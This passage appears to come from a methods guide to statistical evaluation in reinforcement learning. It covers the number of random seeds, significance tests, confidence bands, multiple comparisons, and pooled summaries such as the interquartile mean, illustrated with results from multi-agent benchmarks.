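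If journals and conferences prefer significant results, using few runs makes a larger share of the published findings false. In a hypothetical set of 200 papers with five runs per method, 100 propose a method with no advantage and 100 propose one with an advantage of 0.5 standard deviations. About 5 of the useless methods and 11 of the useful ones would pass the test, so nearly a third of the significant results would be false. With 64 runs per method, about 5 useless methods and 80 useful ones would pass, and only about 6% of the significant results would be false.

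### Independent PPO and MAPPO in the warehouse

The benchmark of Papoudakis and colleagues includes three warehouse tasks, with five runs of each method. In "Tiny 4p", where four robots share a small warehouse, the maximum return was 31.82 ± 10.71 for independent PPO and 49.42 ± 1.22 for MAPPO. The caption calls the ± figures 95% confidence intervals, but the reconstructed climbing-game runs suggest that they are standard deviations calculated with a divisor of five. Multiplying by $\sqrt{5/4}$ gives the usual sample values, 11.97 and 1.36, and then

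$$t=\frac{49.42-31.82}{\sqrt{11.97^2/5+1.36^2/5}}=\frac{17.6}{5.39}\approx 3.27$$

with about 4.1 degrees of freedom. This gives a p-value of about 0.03 and a 95% interval for the difference of roughly 3 to 32. If the caption is right and the ± figures are $t$ intervals, p is about 0.01.

The result favours MAPPO, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. The gap is about 2.1 standard deviations (averaging the two methods' variances), which is close to the smallest effect that five runs can reliably detect. The published figures also fit quite different sets of runs. Four independent PPO runs could have returned about 37 and one about 10, which would mean that training sometimes fails. It is also possible that four returned about 27 and one about 53, in which case independent PPO can beat MAPPO's average but rarely does.

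The same calculation for all three warehouse tasks gives:

| Task | MAPPO's lead | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny 4p | 17.6 | 3 to 32 | 0.03 |
| Small 4p | 7.2 | 2.9 to 11.6 | 0.006 |
| Tiny 2p | 0.9 | −1.7 to 3.6 | 0.44 |

The evidence is strongest in Small 4p because independent PPO's runs varied much less there, even though the lead is less than half the lead in Tiny 4p.

### Which tests keep their error rates

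A threshold of 0.05 guarantees a 5% false positive rate only if the test's assumptions hold. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two sets of five runs of the same DDPG program on the cheetah task, as if they were different algorithms, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). To estimate how often such false positives occur, they took 42 runs of one method, repeatedly drew two groups at random and tested them against each other. With small groups, the bootstrap test found a significant difference in about 10% of cases, and Welch's test in slightly more than 5%.

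The bootstrap is popular because it doesn't assume a normal distribution. It resamples the observed runs with replacement and builds an interval from the spread of the resampled means. Five runs are too few for this to work well. The resampled means vary about 11% less than they should, because the procedure in effect divides by $n$ rather than $n-1$. The interval also extends only about 1.96 standard errors each way, compared with 2.31 for a $t$ interval. Together, these effects make the interval about a quarter too narrow, which implies a false positive rate of around 12%, close to what Colas and colleagues measured.

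In their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues compared six tests on distributions of several shapes. They recommend Welch's test and advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs per method or the permutation test with fewer than ten. Their advice on the permutation test may reflect their implementation more than the test itself. With three runs per method and $d=0.5$, their version found a significant difference 12% of the time, but an exact two-sided test can never find one with so few runs.

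Rank tests, often recommended for data that aren't normal, can give many false positives when the two methods' returns have differently shaped distributions. The Mann–Whitney test does this when one distribution is skewed and the other is symmetric, and more runs make the problem worse. Welch's test had a false positive rate of about 10% in some skewed cases, so Colas and colleagues suggest a significance threshold of 0.01 when in doubt. This is sensible, but it reduces power further.

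No statistical test can account for outcomes that never appeared in the sample. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes a deep Q-network on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, where about 5% of runs end with a very low return. The probability of seeing no such failure is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, in ten runs and 77% in five. A researcher who sees no failures overestimates the mean and underestimates the variation, so the confidence interval is too narrow and centered too high. In one sample of ten runs, four kinds of confidence interval missed the true mean. In this task, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals, and 30 for an accurate mean.

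An interval with weaker assumptions did include the true mean, but it was so wide that detecting a difference from another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs, while the bootstrap needed 30. *Empirical Design* concludes that five runs are almost always too few for strong claims, and that even 30 can be too few if the returns are heavily skewed. It recommends the bootstrap as a default. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* does too, but warns about samples of fewer than about eight, so Welch's test is the better choice for five runs.

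### When shared seeds help

Training both methods on the same seeds can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose both methods have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and their returns on the same seed have a correlation of $\rho$. The difference on one seed then has variance

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

and the number of seeds needed for 80% power falls to about $16(1-\rho)/d^2$. For an effect of 0.5, this is 64 seeds with no correlation, 32 with a correlation of 0.5, and 6 or 7 with a correlation of 0.9. The formula is again too optimistic for small samples, and an exact calculation gives 9 in the last case.

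Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found correlations this high in an economic simulation with 100 households. A learning government set taxes, with or without the option of a universal basic income, and each version ran on the same 22 seeds. The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 across three government objectives and two outcomes. When the government aimed for both growth and equality, the basic income reduced the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 when the runs were paired by seed. Treating the same runs as unrelated gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

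Sharma suggests that training settled into one of a few tax regimes, and that the seed largely determined which one. Adding the basic income changed the policy only slightly. A comparison of two learning methods may not follow this pattern, because a centralised critic can change the course of training from the first update. For example, the comparison of Reveron-Fonseca's two networks gained little from using the same 30 seeds for both. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations* recommends generating the external random events once and replaying them for both methods. In a warehouse, this could give both methods the same starting positions and shelf requests, but the robots' experience would still diverge once they moved differently.

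Pairing reduces the degrees of freedom, which the variance formula does not account for. With five runs per method, a separate test has 8 degrees of freedom if both methods vary equally and a paired test has 4, so the threshold for $t$ rises from 2.31 to 2.78. The correlation must therefore exceed about 0.3 with five seeds, or about 0.14 with ten, before pairing usually gives a narrower interval. If the correlation is negative, pairing makes the estimate itself less precise. A researcher can estimate the correlation from a pilot, but should choose between the paired and the separate test before seeing the final results.

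### When a test finds no difference

A p-value above 0.05 can mean that two methods are equally good, or that the experiment had too few runs to tell them apart. Colas and colleagues show this with two variants of DDPG, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds noise to its network weights. With five runs each, the means were 3,523 and 4,905, and Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1. With ten runs each, the estimated gap changed little (the means were 3,690 and 5,323), but the p-value fell to 0.0037.

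They had used the first five runs to plan the larger experiment and calculated that ten would give about 80% power with a one-sided threshold. A two-sided test would need about 13 for the same power. A pilot of five runs is also unreliable for planning because it can easily underestimate the standard deviation. In one of their examples, a 40% underestimate reduced the planned number of runs from 17 to 7. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, though few researchers trying to save computing time will do this.

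Pesce and Montana (2019) drew a firmer conclusion from non-significant results in *Improving Coordination in Small-Scale Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Memory-Driven Communication*. They extended MADDPG with a shared memory that agents read and write while acting. To check that their results did not depend on the seed, they trained this method, MD-MADDPG, with different seeds on two navigation tasks and tested whether the mean results differed. The p-values were 0.1267 and 0.8357, both above their threshold of 0.001, and they concluded that the method was not sensitive to the seed.

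A threshold of 0.001 makes a real difference between seeds harder to detect, so the desired conclusion, that seeds do not differ, becomes easier to reach. Such a threshold is strict only for claiming a difference. On the task with a p-value of 0.1267, Pesce and Montana report a reward of 129.63 ± 47.26, so seeds could differ by a useful amount without the test detecting it. Showing the mean reward for each seed, with an interval, would have been more informative.

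In Papoudakis and colleagues' table, an asterisk marks a result that does not differ significantly from the best, and it is easy to misread in a similar way. On the StarCraft map 2s_vs_1sc, VDN scored 18.04 ± 0.33, 2.2 below the best method, and received no asterisk. On 3s_vs_5z, it scored 19.03 ± 5.77, 2.1 below the best, and received one. VDN was about as far behind on both maps, but it received an asterisk only on the second because its scores varied much more there.

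To support a claim that two methods are equal, a researcher must choose a margin before seeing the results. The margin is the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and the claim is supported if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. In Tiny 2p, the interval for MAPPO's lead over independent PPO runs from −1.7 to 3.6, so the data support equality within a margin of 5 but not within a margin of 2. Showing equality takes more runs than detecting a difference the size of the margin. If two methods are truly equal, each needs about 84 runs for an 80% chance that the 95% interval lies within a margin of half a standard deviation. Detecting a difference that large with the same probability takes 64 runs each.

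### Many comparisons at once

With a 5% false-positive rate per test, eight independent comparisons between equally good methods have a $1-0.95^8$, or about 34%, chance of producing at least one false positive. In the benchmark table, testing the best method in each of the 25 tasks against the other eight makes 200 tests, apart from exact ties, and Papoudakis and colleagues mention no correction. If all the methods were equally good, 200 tests would produce about ten false positives. Picking the best method from the same results would add more, because luck probably raised its score.

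The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For eight tests, the threshold falls to 0.00625, which raises the smallest effect that five runs can detect with 80% power from 2.0 to about 3.0. An exact permutation test with five runs per method cannot reach that threshold, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.008.

Holm's method is less severe and gives the same protection against even one false positive. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant. In the three warehouse comparisons, Small 4p remains significant with a corrected p-value of about 0.02, while Tiny 4p rises from 0.03 to about 0.06 and is no longer significant. A researcher who had planned to test only Tiny 4p could keep the original 0.03. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead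 limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, which suits a large table better if readers can accept a few errors.

Atif and colleagues planned for this problem in their study of predators and prey by writing down twelve predictions, and the rules for judging them, before measuring how well the trained agents coordinated. A difference counted only if it went the same way in at least eight of ten seeds, passed an exact test corrected for multiple comparisons, and reached a minimum size, such as 5 percentage points for a share. Their largest family had 24 tests. With ten paired seeds, the smallest possible p-value is 0.00195, which becomes 0.047 when multiplied by 24. Ten seeds were just enough, and with nine, no result in that family could have been significant.

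### The cost of more runs

The usual objection to running 20 or 60 seeds of every method is that it takes too much compute. Simulators that run thousands of environments in parallel on a graphics processor shorten each run, although updating the networks still takes time. Researchers can also compare fewer methods. If they used 45 runs to test two methods with 22 seeds each, instead of nine methods with five seeds each, the smallest detectable effect would fall from 2.0 to about 0.9.

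The extra runs don't have to be divided equally between the algorithms. In Tiny 4p, independent PPO accounts for nearly 99% of the squared standard error of the difference. Ten more MAPPO runs would leave the interval for the difference at about ±15, while ten more independent PPO runs would narrow it to about ±7 if the variation between those runs stayed the same.

With a stopping rule, the researcher tests after a few runs and continues only if the result is still unclear, which saves runs when the difference is large. Doing this without adjusting the significance threshold raises the false positive rate, because each test is another chance of error. Four tests at the 5% level, after equal batches of runs, give a combined false positive rate of about 13%. Lowering the threshold for each test to about 0.018 brings the total back to 5%. For two tests the threshold is about 0.029, and the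 difference between the DDPG variants at ten runs would be significant at that level even if the ten runs included the first five. *AdaStop* (2023) presents an adaptive test for comparing deep reinforcement learning agents.

Researchers who can't add runs can still report their results more usefully. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations* recommends giving the difference first, then its interval and the conditions, and the test result last. For Tiny 4p, a researcher would write that MAPPO's mean return was 17.6 (55%) higher, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 32 from five runs each. The interval is no more precise than the test and relies on the same assumptions, but it shows readers that the advantage might be small or very large. Publishing the return of each run also lets others add their own runs to the comparison.

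## What a return curve from a few seeds can and cannot show

Researchers usually report their runs as return curves, and readers judge by eye whether one curve lies clearly above another. Each point on a curve comes from a batch of evaluation episodes. In the papers that Gorsane and colleagues reviewed, the most common choice was 32 episodes every 10,000 steps, which gives 200 evaluation points in a run of 2 million steps. Researchers then average the runs at each point, often smooth the result, and shade a band around it. Many of the reviewed papers did not report the evaluation frequency or the number of episodes, and a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty.

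### From separate runs to one smooth line

The mean curve can follow a path that no run took. Suppose five warehouse teams each jump from a return of 0 to 50, after 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 million steps. Their mean climbs by 10 at each jump and looks like gradual improvement, although every team learned suddenly. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar mismatch after training single-agent PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. On a task that required swinging a pendulum upright, about 30% of the PPO runs failed, and neither the mean curve nor the band around it matched any run.

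Smoothing replaces each point with an average of its neighbours, which removes evaluation noise but also any real instability in the policy. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) measured how much each run's return varied over its last 20 evaluation points. The typical standard deviation within a run was between 5.1 and 21.0 points for two versions of a deep Q-network, depending on the version and the task, and at most 0.6 for the paper's own method. A smoothed plot would make these methods look about equally steady.

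### Six bands for the same runs

Suppose the five runs of a new method end with returns of 20, 70, 75, 80 and 85, and those of a baseline with 43, 48, 50, 53 and 56. The means are 66 and 50. At the right-hand edge of the plot, the band could be any of these:

| Band | New method | Baseline | Impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ± standard error | 54 to 78 | 48 to 52 | Clear win |
| Quartiles | 70 to 80 | 48 to 53 | Even clearer win |
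| Mean ± standard deviation | 40 to 92 | 45 to 55 | Higher mean, erratic method |
| Mean ± 1.96 standard errors | 43 to 89 | 46 to 54 | Unclear |
| 95% $t$ interval | 33 to 99 | 44 to 56 | Very unclear |
| Range | 20 to 85 | 43 to 56 | At least one bad run |

Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.25, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −16 to 48. The two bands that suggest a clear win are therefore misleading about the means. The quartile band also hides the failed run. Five runs are few enough to plot every curve, and readers could then see that four runs beat every baseline run and one lost to them all.

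The standard deviation band hides failures in a less obvious way. If a share $p$ of runs score 0 and the rest score $H$, the band's lower edge is

$$H\left[(1-p)-\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right]$$

which is above 0 whenever fewer than half the runs fail. With 30% failures, the band runs from $0.24H$ to $1.16H$, so it misses every failed run and extends beyond the best possible score. Tanaka and Mahmood's pendulum task shows the same problem. Such shapes are common, since only about 32% of their sets of 100 runs passed a test for a normal distribution. They recommend plotting all runs and highlighting those at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

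Recent multi-agent papers still use different error bands. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) reports one standard deviation over ten seeds, while *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses 95% confidence intervals. For the same runs, a 95% $t$ interval is wider than the standard deviation band with six or fewer runs and narrower with more. Under the conference checklist reproduced in *MAGIC* (2026), another multi-agent paper, researchers should make clear whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error.

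Even a labelled band can be hard to interpret. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues caption their bands "[0.25, 0.75] confidence intervals" of the median win rate, which a reader could mistake for 95% intervals. With five runs, a band from the second-lowest to the second-highest contains the true median only 62.5% of the time. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes its bands as bootstrap intervals, but its formula is the mean ± 1.96 standard errors, which involves no resampling. Gorsane and colleagues recommend a 95% interval "computed over independent evaluation runs", by which they seem to mean episodes. An interval over episodes alone would leave out the variation between training runs.

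### How often the bands contain the truth

The coverage of an interval is the share of repeated experiments in which it contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, but common bands fall short with few runs:

| Runs | Mean ± 1 standard error contains true mean | Mean ± 1.96 standard errors contains true mean | Range contains true median | Range contains the next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
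| 3 | 58% | 81% | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 63% | 88% | 94% | 67% |
| 10 | 66% | 92% | 99.8% | 82% |

The figures for the mean assume normally distributed returns, so skewed or clustered returns can make coverage worse. The figures for the range hold for any continuous distribution. The range misses the true median only if all $n$ runs fall on the same side of it, so it contains the median with probability $1-2(1/2)^n$. The next run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n+1$ runs, so it falls inside the range with probability $(n-1)/(n+1)$. A researcher would need 46 runs to be 95% confident that the range contains at least 90% of all possible runs.

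The multiplier of 1.96 is correct only when the standard deviation is known. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives the $t$ multiplier as 4.303 for three runs and 2.262 for ten. Still, 1.96 remains common. It is the default in the sample code of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* and appears in the formula in *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026).

A narrow band may also be due to chance. With three runs, the observed standard deviation is less than half the true one about 22% of the time; with five runs it is about 9%. Three curves that lie close together are therefore weak evidence that a method is stable.

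Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) chose the number of seeds for *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe single-agent learning, by measuring how the intervals narrowed as they added seeds. The intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and the team settled on ten. The $t$ formula predicts this pattern. For a given standard deviation, the half-width is 2.5 standard deviations with three runs, 1.2 with five, 0.7 with ten and 0.5 with twenty. But the point where narrowing slows follows from the formula and does not show whether the interval is precise enough for a comparison, which depends on how much the methods differ. With five runs, an interval of ±1.2 standard deviations is still far too wide to separate two good methods.

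### Overlapping bands and whole curves

Readers often conclude that two methods do not differ when their 95% intervals overlap. This is wrong because the intervals separate only when the gap between the means exceeds the sum of their half-widths, $w_1+w_2$. The interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap exceeds roughly

$$\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$$

which is smaller. With equal widths, the thresholds are $2w$ and $1.41w$. Suppose two methods have means of 50 and 60 over ten runs each, and both have a standard deviation of 10. Their intervals, 43 to 57 and 53 to 67, overlap. The interval for the difference runs from 0.6 to 19.4, so the result is significant at the 5% level. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, therefore recommend computing an interval for the difference when separate intervals overlap.

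The stated coverage of a band also applies to one evaluation point at a time. With 200 points, the chance that the true curve leaves a pointwise 95% band somewhere can be far higher than 5%. The exact chance depends on how strongly neighbouring points are correlated. If the 200 points behaved like ten independent ones, the whole curve would stay inside the band only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) notes that, in general, the joint coverage of pointwise bands is unknown and usually much too low.

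A simultaneous band uses a larger multiplier to cover the whole curve. With five runs, a Bonferroni correction for 200 points would raise the multiplier from 2.8 to about 12, making the band too wide to be useful. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) finds a smaller multiplier for its epidemic curves by simulating correlated errors along the whole curve, but five training runs are too few to estimate those correlations well. It is safer to compare one summary number per run, and to decide how to calculate it before the experiment, so that a researcher can't search the plot for the stretch where the new method happens to lead.

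### Reducing a curve to one number

The usual summaries differ greatly in how they treat noise. If a team's true win rate is 50% throughout training and it is evaluated 200 times, on 32 fresh battles each time, each evaluation has a standard error of 8.8 percentage points.

| Summary | Expected result | Standard error for one run | Biased upwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final evaluation | 50% | 8.8 points | No |
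| Best evaluation of each run | 74% | – | Yes |
| Best point on the mean curve of five runs | 61% | – | Yes, but less |
| Average over training (area under the curve) | 50% | 0.6 points | No |
| Median of the last ten evaluations | 50% | 3.3 points | Not here |
| Best checkpoint, re-tested on 320 battles | 50% | 2.8 points | Not for that checkpoint |

The more often a method is evaluated, the more its best score overstates its performance. An on-policy method that trains for 20 million steps and is evaluated every 10,000 steps has 2,000 evaluations, and its expected best score rises from 74% to 79% without any learning. Papoudakis and colleagues avoided this difference between methods by evaluating them all equally often. Their maximum return is still biased upwards, but less so because they averaged over the five seeds before taking the maximum.

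Comparing one method's best score during training with another's final score can reverse their ranking. Agarwal and colleagues found this on a benchmark of 26 Atari games. CURL appeared to beat an earlier method, DER, but CURL's published scores were based on maxima during training, while DER's came from the end of training. When the researchers scored DER the same way as CURL, its results were far above CURL's published ones. When they ran both methods themselves and evaluated each at the end of training, the results strongly favoured DER.

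Area under the curve has the least noise because it uses every evaluation. It suits a team that has to earn reward while it learns, but the ranking can depend on how long training lasts. Suppose method A reaches a return of 60 after 0.2 million steps and stays there, while method B stays at 0 for a million steps and then reaches 80. Over 2 million steps, A averages 54 and B averages 40. Over 10 million steps, A averages 59 and B averages 72.

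For each seed in StarCraft, Yu and colleagues used the median of the last ten evaluations. This median is much steadier than the final evaluation alone, but it does not reflect occasional collapses. A team that loses every battle in three of the ten evaluations can still have a high median.

Gorsane and colleagues recommend re-testing the best checkpoint, a measure they call the absolute metric and take from Colas and colleagues. The researcher saves the best joint policy found during training and plays ten times the usual number of evaluation episodes with it. Because these episodes are new, the score no longer includes the luck that helped the checkpoint get selected. If the policy really improves and then declines, the re-tested score will still be higher than the final one. The higher score is appropriate when the people using the method could also save and test checkpoints.

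These choices can decide whether an independent or a centralised method appears better. Formanek and colleagues trained two baselines from recorded data on a simulated ant robot divided among several agents, with ten seeds each. One was independent DDPG with an added term for imitating the data, and the other was MADDPG with conservative Q-learning (CQL). On the data set labelled "Good" for the task 4x2 Ant, they report:

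| Summary | Independent DDPG | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Final return | 267 ± 75 | 103 ± 604 |
| Maximum return | 978 ± 3 | 1,191 ± 642 |
| Average return | 401 ± 283 | 541 ± 628 |

The independent method leads on final return, and MADDPG leads on the other two summaries. The ± figures are standard deviations. None of the three differences is significant in a Welch test, so the data do not support any ranking. A researcher who reported only the means could still make either method look better by choosing which summary to report.

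### The stopping point can choose the winner

More seeds cannot settle which algorithm is better if the return curves really cross. Formanek and colleagues compared QMIX with CQL and behaviour cloning on the StarCraft map 8m, using ten seeds. The lead changed between 25,000 and 50,000 training updates because QMIX deteriorated in the second half of training. A hundred seeds would make each result more certain, but the ranking at 25,000 updates would still differ from the ranking at 50,000.

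When to stop training depends on how the method will be used. If users can test the team in the simulator during training, they can stop QMIX near its peak, and the comparison should allow this. But methods that learn from recorded data are often meant for situations where such tests are expensive or impossible. In those situations, choosing 25,000 updates after seeing the curve uses information the user would not have. Formanek and colleagues recommend fixing the same training budget for every algorithm in advance.

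*Empirical Design* treats a curve that is still rising when training ends as a measure of early learning, and suggests running longer to see where it levels off. A shorter run is fine if early learning is the question, but it cannot show which method is better in the long run.

### Bold type in results tables

Many papers condense their curves into a table and put the best results in bold. Yu and colleagues set every value within one standard deviation of the best in bold. For three methods on the StarCraft map 6h_vs_8z, they report these median win rates over six seeds, with standard deviations in brackets:

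| Method | Win rate | Bold? |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, main version | 88.3 (3.7) | Yes |
| MAPPO, alternative critic input | 85.9 (30.9) | Yes |
| Independent PPO | 84.4 (33.3) | Yes |

The standard deviations suggest that the methods are not equally good, although the bold type implies that they are. No win rate can exceed 100%, so six runs with a median of 85.9 and a standard deviation of 30.9 must include at least one below 40%. Five runs at about 86% and one at about 10% would fit. The main version of MAPPO shows no sign of such failures. A user who can do only one training run should probably prefer it, although six seeds give a poor estimate of how often the other methods fail.

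The rule also makes it easier for a method to qualify when its runs vary more. Independent PPO is 3.9 points below the best value, which has a standard deviation of 3.7, so it qualifies only because its own runs vary so much. On both 3s_vs_3z and 3m, the best method wins 100% of battles and QMIX wins 96.9%. QMIX is in bold on 3s_vs_3z, where its standard deviation is 12.5, but not on 3m, where it is 1.3.

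The rule also does not account for the number of runs. A gap of one standard deviation between two means gives a $t$ of only 1.7 with six runs each, but 5 with fifty runs each. The methods would count as tied under the rule in both cases, although the second result is very strong evidence of a difference.

*DCUR* (2021), a single-agent paper with five runs per condition, instead bolds every result whose standard error bar overlaps that of the best result. This rule takes account of the number of runs, but it separates methods too easily. If two methods vary equally across runs, their bars stop overlapping at a $t$ of 1.41, which two equally good methods would exceed in about one comparison in five. An interval for each method's difference from the best would also take account of the number of runs, without separating methods so easily, though choosing the best from the same data still favours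 lucky methods.

### How many seeds different claims need

One successful run is enough to show that a method can learn a task, if the team also succeeds in fresh evaluation episodes. Showing that the method learns it reliably takes many more runs. If all $n$ runs succeed, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is the value of $p$ for which $p^n=0.05$. This gives 37% for three runs, 55% for five and 74% for ten. In *Temporal-Causal Inference*, 50 successes in 50 runs give a 95% interval from 92.9% to 100%, using a slightly different formula. For ten runs that all fail, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 26% on the success rate.

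A claim about learning speed needs a single measure for each run, such as the number of steps until the win rate first reaches 80%. Researchers should choose the threshold before looking at the curves and count runs that never reach it as slower than every run that does. Leaving those runs out would favour a method that either learns quickly or fails.

In the table, $\sigma$ is each measure's standard deviation across runs. The entries for "A beats B" and "A learns faster" are the smallest true differences that a $t$-test detects with 80% power. The entries for equality are the half-widths of the confidence interval for the difference when the two observed means are identical, so a claim of equality needs a margin at least that wide. All three rows assume roughly normal data and equal variance.

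| Claim | 1 seed | 3 seeds | 5 seeds | 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This can be learned" | Yes, if the run succeeds | Yes, if any run succeeds | Yes, if any run succeeds | Yes, if any run succeeds |
| "This is learned reliably" (all runs succeed) | Success rate at least 5% | At least 37% | At least 55% | At least 74% |
| "A beats B on this task" | No | If the gap is about $3.1\sigma$ | About $2.0\sigma$ | About $1.3\sigma$ |
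| "A learns faster" | No | If the gap in speed is about $3.1\sigma$ | About $2.0\sigma$ | About $1.3\sigma$ |
| "A and B are equal" | No | Only within $\pm2.3\sigma$ | Only within $\pm1.5\sigma$ | Only within $\pm0.9\sigma$ |

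## Pooling tasks, choosing tasks and the proposed standard protocol

With five runs per method, a researcher can reliably detect only a difference of about two standard deviations on one task. Most papers test several tasks, though, and together the runs hold much more information. Suppose a researcher trains two methods five times each on 14 StarCraft maps, and the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma$ on every map. The average difference over all the maps then has a standard error of

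$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{5\times 14}} \approx 0.17\,\sigma$$

compared with $0.63\,\sigma$ for a single map. The smallest average difference that the researcher can detect with 80% power falls from $2.0\,\sigma$ to about $0.5\,\sigma$.

In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues proposed statistics for such pooled results. They had single-agent learning on Atari games in mind, but the statistics also suit a team that shares one reward, because they need only one score per run.

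### Pooled statistics on a small example

Returns from different tasks need a common scale before anyone can pool them. For Atari, the usual choice is the human-normalised score

$$\frac{x-x_{\text{random}}}{x_{\text{human}}-x_{\text{random}}}$$

where $x$ is the return of one run and the other two terms are the returns of random play and of a human player. A score of 0 is no better than random play, and 1 matches the human.

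The next table gives invented scores, already on such a scale, for two methods with three runs on each of four tasks. The last column compares every centralised run with every independent run on the same task and counts a tie as half a win.

| Task | Independent | Centralised | Pairs won by centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 8.5 of 9 |
| 2 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 | 8 of 9 |
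| 3 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.65 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.70 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | 0.90, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0 of 9 |

To find the interquartile mean (IQM), we put all 12 scores of a method in order, drop the lowest three and the highest three, and average the rest:

$$\text{IQM}_{\text{ind}}=\frac{0.40+0.40+0.50+0.50+0.60+0.65}{6}\approx 0.51$$

$$\text{IQM}_{\text{cen}}=\frac{0.45+0.50+0.55+0.55+0.60+0.65}{6}=0.55$$

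Agarwal and colleagues prefer the IQM to both the mean and the median over tasks. One or two extreme tasks can dominate the mean, while the median depends on only one or two tasks in the middle and needs more runs to be as precise as the IQM.

The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of method $X$ beats a random run of method $Y$ on a randomly chosen task. For $M$ tasks, with $N$ runs of $X$ and $K$ runs of $Y$ on each, the estimate is

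$$P(X>Y)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}S(x_{m,i},\,y_{m,j})$$

where $S$ is 1 if the run of $X$ scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. In the example, this gives $(8.5+8+7+0)/36$, or about 0.65 in favour of the centralised method. The number carries no information about the size of a win, so a method that is always slightly better gets the same 100% as one that is always far better.

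A performance profile plots, for every threshold $\tau$, the share of a method's scores above $\tau$. If one method's curve is higher everywhere, that method is ahead at every threshold. The optimality gap measures how far scores fall short of a target, usually 1. For a target of 1, it is the average of $\max(0,\,1-x)$ over the scores $x$, so lower is better and scores above the target count the same as scores equal to it.

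| Summary | Independent | Centralised | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.54 | 0.51 | Independent |
| IQM | 0.51 | 0.55 | Centralised |
| Optimality gap | 0.46 | 0.49 | Independent |
| Share of scores above 0.40 | 58% | 75% | Centralised |
| Share of scores above 0.85 | 25% | 0% | Independent |

The summaries disagree because of task 4, where the independent method is far ahead. The independent method's three scores on that task are its highest and the centralised method's three are its lowest, so the IQM drops all six. Agarwal and colleagues also found that rankings of real methods can depend on which summary is used.

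### Intervals for a pooled score

The recommended interval comes from a stratified bootstrap. In the example, a researcher would draw three runs with replacement from task 1, three from task 2 and so on, compute the IQM of the 12 drawn scores, and repeat this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these IQMs. Drawing within each task keeps the mix of tasks the same in every resample.

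Pooling tasks does not fully correct the bootstrap's error with small samples, because the resampled runs vary too little within each task, however many tasks there are. For a simple average over many tasks, a nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true value only about 89% of the time with three runs per task, 92% with five and 94% with ten. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained several methods 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and drew small samples from those runs. Five to ten runs per game were enough for reasonable pooled intervals, while three gave intervals that were too narrow. Intervals for a single game needed 20 to 30 runs.

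These intervals also treat the set of tasks as fixed. In the example, the centralised method's mean score is 0.03 lower, with a standard error of about 0.06 from the variation between runs. If we instead treat the four tasks as a sample from a larger family, the standard error rises to 0.24, because the difference between the methods varies so much from task to task. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the tasks as well as the runs, their intervals also became much wider. More seeds would reduce only the error from variation between runs, so a researcher who wants to draw conclusions about new tasks needs to test on more tasks.

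### What a pooled score can hide

A method can lead clearly on a pooled score and still be the wrong choice for many of the tasks in the pool. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* shaped the evaluation in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), which tests an ensemble version of an Atari algorithm called BBF with five seeds on 26 games. The ensemble version has an IQM of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for BBF, but it outperforms BBF on only 15 of the 26 games. If each game were a coin toss, the ensemble version would win at least 15 about 28% of the time. The IQM and the count of wins measure different things, and a reader who cares about one game needs the result for that game.

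In cooperative tasks, the IQM's insensitivity to failed runs may be a disadvantage. If a method learns nothing on three of 14 maps, those runs make up 21% of its scores, and the IQM drops all of them. The method could then tie with one that learns every map. Someone who wants a method that works on an unfamiliar task would probably care about those three maps.

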